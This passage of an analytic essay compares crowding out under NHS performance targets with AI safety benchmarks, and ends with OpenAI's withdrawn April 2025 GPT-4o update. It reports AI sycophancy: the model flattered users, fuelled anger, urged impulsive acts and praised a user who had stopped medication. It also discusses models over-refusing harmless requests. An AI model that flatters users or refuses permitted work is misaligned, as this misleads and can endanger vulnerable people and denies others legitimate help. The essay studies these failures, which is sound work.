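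Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), investigated whether doctors neglected care outside the scheme. They used the electronic records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They kept 42 of 428 published indicators of good care, rejecting those whose medical evidence or recording method had changed substantially. The scheme rewarded 23 of the activities these indicators measured. The 19 unrewarded activities included testing the blood glucose of patients with high blood pressure.

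Most of this care was already improving before 2004, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the benefits of the bonus and could have hidden neglect. Doran and colleagues instead projected each activity's trend from the three years between 2000 and 2003 and compared the projection with what doctors did. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

| Type of care | First year of the bonus | Third year |
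|---|---|---|
| Rewarded tests and checks | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unrewarded tests and checks | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The bonus had no clear effect on unrewarded care in the first year. By the third year this care was still improving, but it was below where its earlier trend would have put it. Among patients with high blood pressure, for example, the share with a blood glucose test on record rose from 46 per cent in 2002–03 to 78 per cent in 2006–07, but the earlier trend would have taken it to 91 per cent.

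Doran and colleagues call the harm small, but the gains had also shrunk by then, and the average shortfall on unrewarded tests was larger than the average gain on rewarded ones. Most practices had passed the maximum thresholds for most rewarded activities in the first year, so they had no financial reason to improve further on them. The four largest early gains, each above 30 points, took little effort because they came from recording whether patients smoked.

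### Doubts about the trend

The result depends on what doctors would have done without the bonus. In online responses that The BMJ (2011) published with the study, Wharam, Serumaga and Soumerai objected that three years were too few to establish a trend, that there was no control group, and that improvement would probably have levelled off anyway. Doran and colleagues replied that no control group was possible because the scheme covered the whole country. Their model allowed for improvement slowing as an activity approached 100 per cent, and it had fitted the earlier years well.

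The projections may still have been too high. Six of the 23 rewarded activities also ended up below their projected levels. In the third year, for instance, practices tested the cholesterol of 93 per cent of diabetic patients, against a projection of 96 per cent. The bonus is unlikely to have drawn effort away from the work it paid for, so part of the shortfall in unrewarded care may also be due to projections that were too high. But this doesn't easily explain the larger shortfalls. Drug treatment for osteoporosis, which earned no bonus, had plenty of room to improve, yet it reached 59 per cent of patients instead of the projected 73.

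Wharam and colleagues also suspected that practices had become more careful about recording care that earned money. Doran and colleagues' results for individual activities are evidence against this explanation for the losses. The seven unrewarded activities that fell significantly below trend were all laboratory tests, whose results mostly reach practices' computers automatically. The two unrewarded checks that staff make and record themselves, blood pressure in younger adults and weight in patients with osteoarthritis, did not fall below trend.

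A family doctor who supported the scheme raised a different objection in The BMJ, calling the unrewarded activities "a motley collection of things", some important and some minor, but none as important as the rewarded ones. He saw no reason to take the blood pressure of a young man who had come about an injury. Wharam and colleagues had made a related point, that doctors might have come to favour the rewarded activities even without the money. Doran and colleagues replied that guidelines recommended every activity in the study, and that some had been left out of the scheme for political or practical reasons. They added that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had changed their priorities just as the money arrived. These are good reasons to think the bonus caused the shift, but they do not show how much patients lost. If the family doctor was right about the value of the unrewarded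 activities, moving effort away from them did little harm.

### Seeing the same doctor

The tests in that study were unscored but easy to count. Continuity of care, meaning seeing a doctor who already knows the patient, is closer to the goals that are hard to score. Campbell and colleagues (2009) studied it in *Effects of pay for performance on the quality of primary care in England*, using patient surveys alongside case notes from two points before the bonus and two after. The systematic review *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. In the first year, recorded care improved for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease. Patients reported a small but statistically significant decline in continuity.

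*The impact of remuneration, extrinsic and intrinsic incentives*, a review of research on pay in primary care, describes another survey by Campbell and colleagues. The survey found no significant change between 2003 and 2007 in patients' ratings of communication, coordination, nursing or overall satisfaction, but patients became less likely to say that they could get an appointment with their usual doctor.

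That loss of continuity may have been a side effect of a different measure, not of the bonus. A separate target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) recall that in 2005 a voter confronted the prime minister, Tony Blair, about the many local health bodies that would not book appointments further ahead because of the target. Under such a rule, a patient who was happy to wait a week for a familiar doctor could not do so.

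Staff also noticed losses that no survey had measured. According to Ho and colleagues, many people working in general practice told interviewers that the focus on QOF indicators left less attention for patients' own concerns.

### When the bonus stopped

The NHS removed many indicators from the scheme in 2014, and Scotland abolished its bonus in 2016 while England kept one. Scotland's decision gave researchers the comparison group they had lacked when the scheme launched in 2004. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared recorded care at 979 Scottish practices, with 5.6 million patients, and 7,921 English practices, with 56 million.

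Ho and colleagues combine these results with those of earlier studies. For 31 indicators that lost their reward, the median fall in recorded care, relative to the previous trend, was 10.7 percentage points after one year and 12.8 after three. These losses were larger than the gains from introducing rewards, which had a median of 6.1 points after one year and only 0.7 after three. The two sets of figures cover different indicators, but the pattern is similar for 14 groups of indicators with data on both changes. After three years, the median gain from a new reward was 1.4 points and the median loss from withdrawing one was 3.9.

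Ho and colleagues suggest that payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation to keep up the work. This would be a second kind of crowding out, which the multitask model does not include because it assumes that how much people care about the work is fixed. Practices may instead have kept advising women with epilepsy before pregnancy but stopped recording it when payment ended, since few had routinely recorded this advice until the scheme paid them to.

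Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, studied checks on weight, cholesterol and alcohol for people with serious mental illness. The number of patients with recorded checks fell immediately when the rewards for them were removed and rose immediately when they were restored. But another study in Ho and colleagues' review found that simple checks barely declined after losing their reward, apparently because they were still needed to meet other rewarded indicators.

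In Tower Hamlets, in east London, health officials let practices replace the national scheme with a local one that promoted more holistic care, without losing money. Of the 36 practices, 29 accepted. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found a small but statistically significant reduction in performance. They measured performance using the national scheme's data, so they could not capture any benefits to patients from more holistic care that fell outside the old indicators.

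### Star ratings and the eye clinic

Hospitals faced a harsher system. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each NHS organisation in England an annual star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of target into one published score. Waiting times were among the most important targets, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this "targets and terror".

The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. The English improvement is therefore hard to attribute to general progress in medicine or management.

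Hospitals' own figures probably overstated the improvement. For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey remembered leaving within that time. The survey figure had still risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients' answers also showed an improvement.

Bevan and Hood gathered evidence of harm from inspectors' reports, auditors' spot checks, doctors' surveys and a parliamentary inquiry. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering the building. Like the law schools that hired their own graduates, these organisations improved a figure without improving the service it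 was meant to measure.

Bevan and Hood's definition of gaming also covers poorer performance where no target applies, which is crowding out in the sense used here. In their gravest example, an eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The clinic was in Bristol, according to the BMJ article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* Its waiting times for new patients may have been accurate. The case comes close to passing all three parts of the test for crowding out, because the clinic improved its measured work by taking appointments away from unmeasured work.

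Some ambulance services may have made a similar trade-off between town and countryside. Critics alleged that they moved depots from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more patients within eight minutes. This would raise the overall percentage of patients reached in time but make rural patients wait longer.

It is unclear how typical such cases were. Bevan and Hood complain that nobody systematically audited the figures, so evidence of gaming emerged by chance. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target. The BMJ article reports that auditors who checked data at 55 hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, found errors but judged the national trends reliable. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care. If hospitals had commonly earned stars by neglecting intensive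 care, the highest-rated ones should have provided worse intensive care than the rest.

### A national search for side effects

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for harm in national data instead of individual scandals. They examined one target, the four-hour limit on emergency department waits, at all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They distinguished gaming from "effort substitution", their term for reducing effort on unmeasured work. Waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of any of the side effects people had predicted for this target.

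*Effort as Investment*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers (Friedman and Kelman, 2007), offers the explanation that hospitals respond to a temporary reward by investing in their staff and organisation, and that these investments keep producing benefits after the reward ends. The data fitted this theory, since performance rose before and after the rewarded periods as well as during them. Doctors had told the British Medical Association that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. If that had been the main response, performance should have dropped back once the measuring stopped.

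Smaller-scale evidence supports this. Becker's Hospital Review summarises a study of 15 emergency departments that found no change between 2003 and 2006 in admissions, deaths in the department or return visits within a week. Return visits that led to admission rose at first, then fell back to their old level.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the target did distort medical decisions, but that patients benefited anyway. They used bunching, the unusual number of patients who leave just before a deadline, to estimate what would have happened without the deadline. The target shortened the waits it affected by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, a change not visible in the averages for the 15 departments. Mortality fell by 14 per cent.

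More admissions, rather than shorter waits, might have saved those lives. In their summary for VoxEU, Gruber and colleagues compare groups of patients and find that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, not in those with the largest rise in admissions. They caution that this comparison does not prove causation. If shorter waits did save lives, progress on the scored goal directly helped an unscored one, as in the bottom row of the multitask table.

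These findings conflict less than they appear to. Bevan and Hood's worst case concerned eye appointments, while Kelman and Friedman studied emergency departments. Even if both had studied the same target, 25 injured patients at one hospital would hardly change a national average, and a collection of scandals can't show what the average hospital did. The two accounts disagree only about how much the four-hour target itself led hospitals to game or neglect other work. Kelman and Friedman's result suggests that practices such as cancelling operations were too rare or too brief to affect the national figures, but not that they never happened. Bevan himself took the side of targets in a 2009 debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009), arguing that they had produced real improvements in care.

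### Spare capacity and the size of the losses

Growing budgets probably helped to protect unscored care. One response to Doran and colleagues in The BMJ pointed out that NHS spending was rising quickly when the bonus began. Practices could hire staff to do the rewarded work without dropping anything else, so patients mostly lost new care that the same money might have bought. This fits the finding that unrewarded care kept improving, but more slowly. The writer warned that losses would be easier to notice once budgets tightened. Medical Xpress (2023) reports a similar argument about NHS targets in general, that where demand exceeds capacity, managers may push staff to meet the target "to the exclusion of almost everything else", or resort to gaming.

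The eye clinic fits this account if new and follow-up patients were competing for the same limited appointments. Emergency departments had more ways to meet their target without taking care away from other patients, since they could treat the same patients sooner by working faster. Ho and colleagues report that rewarding family doctors for recording health risks and giving advice on smoking improved the same activities among patients whom the rewards did not cover.

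Measured against earlier trends, both the lasting gains and the typical losses in family medicine were small. Across all the rewarded indicators in Ho and colleagues' review, the median gain after three years was 0.7 percentage points, and the median loss on the 19 unrewarded indicators was 1.9 percentage points. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by 7.7 per cent relative to unrelated admissions for the conditions in the scheme, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths from those conditions fell no faster than a comparison with other countries would predict. The four-hour target has a better record, with a large fall in waiting, an estimated fall in mortality and no loss visible in national data.

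## What AI safety benchmarks measure

The NHS scheme paid doctors for work that was plainly medical care, so researchers could go straight to asking what happened to care outside the scheme. With AI companies, researchers first need to ask whether scored safety work is really safety work. If a safety score rises whenever a company trains a larger model, the company can raise its score without doing any work specifically on safety.

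### Separating safety from general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this was true of models that are now several generations old. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for passing off ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety.

The researchers started with 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that makes a model useful in conversation. For each group, they collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense. This produced a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

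They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

capability scoreᵢ = (B·PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation among chat models and 78 per cent among base models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, the smaller Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, smaller still, scored −7.56.

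Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the same models' capability scores and their results on each safety benchmark, with results arranged so that higher always meant safer. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they put the models in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so a safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with the capability score is hardly distinct from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

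| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by an AI model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models | 0.62 |
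| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes about social groups | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked general ability. The individual correlations are rough because the study covered only 26 models. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.

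Many of the benchmarks near the top of the table test what a model knows. A model can score well on ETHICS by recognising the right thing to do, even if it would not do it. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy benchmark test how a model behaves, and more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour but warn against relying on it without measuring. The sycophancy result matters for a model's effect on its users because it shows that a benchmark already measured a narrow form of flattery in 2024, and that larger models were not fixing the problem.

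### How ability gets into a safety score

The measurement of calibration provides the clearest example of how a safety score can end up rewarding ability. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Developers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose that a model states confidence c and is right a share p of the time. Its Brier score is then

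(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks towards zero as the model gets closer to answering everything correctly. A model that says it is 60 per cent sure and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model that always claims to be certain and is right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, yet its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which looks much better.

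Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between chat models' performance on the Brier score and their accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.20 when they used a measure based on the first term alone. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes, but it misleads when a company compares its new model with its old one.

### Whether a correlation discredits a benchmark

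A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary by Ren and colleagues, objected that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may also have had more safety work. The correlation would then reflect the history of AI development rather than a fault in the benchmark. The reader added that if companies began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the weapons benchmark would start to correlate positively with capability, even though its questions had not changed.

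One of the study's authors accepted that the correlations do not prove causation and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow. The author thought the method worked best on models trained in similar ways. The results for base models partly test whether safety training explains the correlations, since companies do much of that training after pretraining. The correlation for TruthfulQA was 0.70 among base models and 0.81 among chat models, and for MT-Bench it was 0.64 and 0.79. Later safety training therefore can't explain most of the relationship for these two benchmarks, although more careful selection of pretraining data still might.

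A high correlation is also good news if the benchmark captures the property, because it would mean that the property improves as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such problems to capability researchers and work on those that scale does not solve. That advice depends on how well the benchmark captures the property. A model might improve on 817 questions about misconceptions and still deceive people in ways the questions do not test.

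The advice to report correlations can't be applied to a goal that has no benchmark. Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study for this reason. A funder who followed their method strictly would have no figure for transparency.

These correlations also change what the multitask model predicts. A safety team rewarded for a higher TruthfulQA score can get much of the improvement from a larger model without working on the problem, so its unscored work need not suffer. Benchmarks like this mostly do harm by misleading people who read the scores. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability in these data, so rewarding it would draw staff towards it. The benchmarks that best isolate safety may therefore be the most likely to crowd out unscored safety work.

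### Different tests of the same thing

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They applied two checks that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised for psychological tests in 1959. The first is that tests of the same thing should rank models in much the same order, and the second is that tests of different things should agree less.

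The capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Tests of reasoning ranked models much as tests of knowledge did, which suggests that both kinds of test measure the same general ability. Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Among benchmarks for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations that were near zero or negative. A company's model could rank near the top on one test of bias and near the bottom on another, and the company could publish only the better result.

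Good benchmarks may agree only weakly because they measure different faults. A model might be biased against women in hiring advice but not against a religion in a story. But a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI model, predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues compared gender and race questions from several bias benchmarks and found that gender and race results from the same benchmark were more alike than gender results from different benchmarks.

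Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already found that scores on one part of BBQ, in which the passage does contain the answer, had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. They criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on that part as evidence of safety.

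### How researchers build the tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues say such definitions are common in alignment and give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. When two reviewers read the same paper, their judgements agreed only moderately well.

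In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk each could find. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) tested only for known problems, using fixed prompts or scenarios. Another 33 searched for new examples of a known kind of problem, for instance by generating attacks automatically. Only two could reveal a problem that nobody had anticipated. Even within scored safety work, then, the tests are concentrated where they are easiest to write.

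Yu and colleagues also found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm. In safety engineering, risk depends on how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. A pass rate measures neither, because a rude remark and a recipe for poison count equally, regardless of how often people ask for each.

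The paper proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. In its example, Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm. These make up about 50 in every 100,000 real queries, which implies roughly one unrefused request per 100,000. The model refused 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which make up 5,930 per 100,000, so about 900 would go unrefused. (The paper prints 120, which does not follow from its own inputs.) Fairly similar refusal rates can therefore leave numbers of unrefused requests that differ by a factor of several hundred. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, and it does not measure how much harm each answer does.

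### The case for benchmarks

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are fundamentally broken but researchers can fix them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the usual criticisms: fixed tests narrow research goals, invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do, and their results often fail to carry over to the real world.

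One defence of benchmarks is that they restrain a field in which researchers have always tried whatever they liked, without agreed rules of method. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the benchmark as the only thing that moderates this activity. A shared test can also settle disputes that argument can't. In 2012, a neural network easily beat other programs on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, which helped start the boom in deep learning.

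There is evidence that such tests deserve some trust for how they rank models. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web material, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise making it as different as possible. When they trained the main image models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their accuracy figures did not carry over. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

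This defence is weaker for safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks on the same subject often rank models differently. The comparison with ImageNot is not quite fair, because ImageNot repeated one task with new pictures, while two bias benchmarks may set different tasks. A safety framework also needs more than a ranking, because its thresholds are absolute scores, and absolute scores did not carry over.

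Ren and colleagues also defend benchmarks on the grounds that argument alone has a poor record. One could reasonably argue that resistance to attacks is a separate safety property, since a clever person can still be poisoned, or that it comes with general ability, since a truly intelligent system would not fall for simple tricks. When Ren and colleagues measured it, the correlation between resistance and capability was 0.82 for an older test built from deliberately difficult questions and −0.28 for a modern automated jailbreak. It took benchmarks to show that the answer depends on the kind of attack.

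### What companies advertise

A benchmark can influence a company only if somebody there cares about the score, and launch announcements are one sign of which scores matter to a company. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. None of the 231 benchmarks they found addressed bias, potential harms or safety problems such as resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. They classified two as tests of whether answers about health are accurate and safe. Counting those as safety benchmarks would bring the share to just under 1 per cent.

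The most popular benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, which appeared in 47 per cent of the announcements. GPQA Diamond, which consists of very hard science questions, came second. Its creators made it for safety experiments on how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, but companies use it to advertise how much their models know. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between GPQA and general capability, so the companies' reading of the score is arguably more accurate.

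A benchmark's quality seems to have little effect on whether companies choose it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60 per cent of the benchmark's mentions in the announcements came after that. Companies are also building more of the tests themselves. In 36 cases, a developer reported its model's result on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created.

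Baack and colleagues deliberately left out system cards and similar documents, where companies usually report safety tests, so the absence of safety from announcements shows what companies think will impress customers, not what they test. Broader evidence from the published record points the same way but is less stark. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but far fewer do so on benchmarks of safety, fairness and related goals. AI News reports that most cells in the survey's table for these goals are empty, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks. A company with an empty cell may still have run a test that it designed for itself or chose not to publish.

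Outsiders do most of the published testing of a model's social effects after its release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that reported such tests. Third parties produced 211 of them, companies testing only their own models produced 17, and companies testing both their own and rivals' models produced 20.

These gaps are poor evidence that companies neglect safety goals because they are hard to measure. Yu and colleagues found 210 safety benchmarks, so a company that wanted to include a safety score in its announcement could have done so. When companies leave out scored and unscored safety goals alike, it is more likely because safety scores do not help sell models, or because a mediocre score would hurt the company. Competition over capability scores could still draw effort away from safety as a whole. But the data cover a single year, so they cannot show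 whether safety results were ever more prominent.

### Researchers who distrust the rankings

Some AI researchers use rankings they distrust, much as law school deans followed a ranking that many of them thought was wrong. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, about leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by benchmark results or users' votes. All eight distrusted the rankings but still treated them as a rough guide. Seven said that companies can train models to do well on a fixed test. One mentioned Meta, which had tried many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and entered one that differed substantially from the model it released.

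That last finding is less solid than it sounds, because five of the eight researchers had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. The pressure to follow the rankings fell mostly on the three who worked on language processing. All three said that reviewers expect a paper to compare its method with the top-ranked models, while researchers in human–computer interaction and in privacy reported no such demand. As with the law schools, people who privately doubted a ranking still felt pressure to follow it when others used it to judge their work. Pressure can also drive people away from what the rankings cover. One language researcher looked for topics that the leaderboards covered badly because it was easier to do something new there.

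None of the eight interviewees spoke as a member of an AI company's safety staff, and eight people are too few to represent the field. Still, the interviews suggest that scored goals may crowd out unscored ones wherever a reviewer, manager or customer demands a score.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

The closest thing to crowding out in the benchmark data concerns how often models refuse requests. Early safety benchmarks that counted refusals would have given full marks to a model that refused everything. Safety scores did not show any damage from excessive refusal until researchers added over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that the two kinds of benchmark rank models in nearly opposite order. The two goals therefore appear to compete, which is a condition for crowding out.

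A comparison of models at one time cannot show that the first benchmarks caused the excessive caution. Companies may instead have made their models overcautious because they feared bad publicity from a single harmful answer. If the benchmarks were the cause, over-refusal should have grown while companies competed on refusal alone, and should have eased after benchmarks such as OR-Bench began to penalize it in 2024. Desai and colleagues have published the answers of all 53 models, 27 of them released before October 2024, so a researcher could begin to check this. These studies contain no comparable record for transparency or accountability, or for how a company's staff divide their time between scored and unscored work.

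## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has described in unusual detail a decision in which it weighed good test scores against the doubts of its own staff. Published benchmark results do not show how companies make such decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too heavily. The update had done well on OpenAI's numerical tests, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

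According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions had shown that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

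Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean telling people what they want to hear. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking up "so clearly and powerfully".

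### How approval became a reward

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

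A simplified example shows how the new signal could weaken the old ones. Let P be an answer's rating on the primary reward signal, F its rating on user feedback, and w the weight on feedback, so that

total reward = (1 − w)P + wF

Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a bad business plan. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the primary reward signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, training favours the flattering answer once the weight on feedback passes 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The primary signal is as accurate as before but no longer decides the outcome on its own. OpenAI gives the same kind of explanation, saying that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

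The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. In the example, three changes that each cut the frank answer's lead by 0.8 points would all pass when tested separately, because the frank answer would still be 1.2 points ahead. Together they would put the flattering answer 0.4 points ahead.

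### What the checks covered

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before releasing the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The table combines the two accounts.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
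| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff's impressions after long use of the model | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help malicious users, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
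| Small trials with users (A/B tests) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them covered deliberate misuse, whereas this update could harm people using it in good faith. OpenAI also tested its most advanced models for severe dangers such as cyberattacks, under a Preparedness Framework that covers only measurable risks. It had tests for deception and false statements too, but used them more to follow progress than to block a release.

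The user trials were a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would also win it in the trials. Whether users return daily is a similarly weak measure, since they may come back because the answers helped them or because the answers pleased them. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study does not prove that heavy use is harmful, but it is evidence against treating frequent use as a sign of benefit.

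### The numbers against the testers

OpenAI's staff called the winning version HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI had to decide whether "the subjective flags of the expert testers" alone were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released HH because the users in the trial liked it, and now says this was the wrong call. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers.

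The testers' concern matched a goal already in OpenAI's Model Spec, which, as Georgetown Law points out, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Progress toward this goal could be scored. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and researchers had published others. OpenAI's own researchers were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but OpenAI had not made this work part of its release process. The existing tests might still have missed some of the problems. For instance, a test of whether a model repeats the user's opinion would not necessarily reveal that it encourages people to act on impulse.

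The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI may have meant only that its formal testing did not list sycophancy as something to check. If the employees are right, the company overruled a specific warning rather than just a vague feeling.

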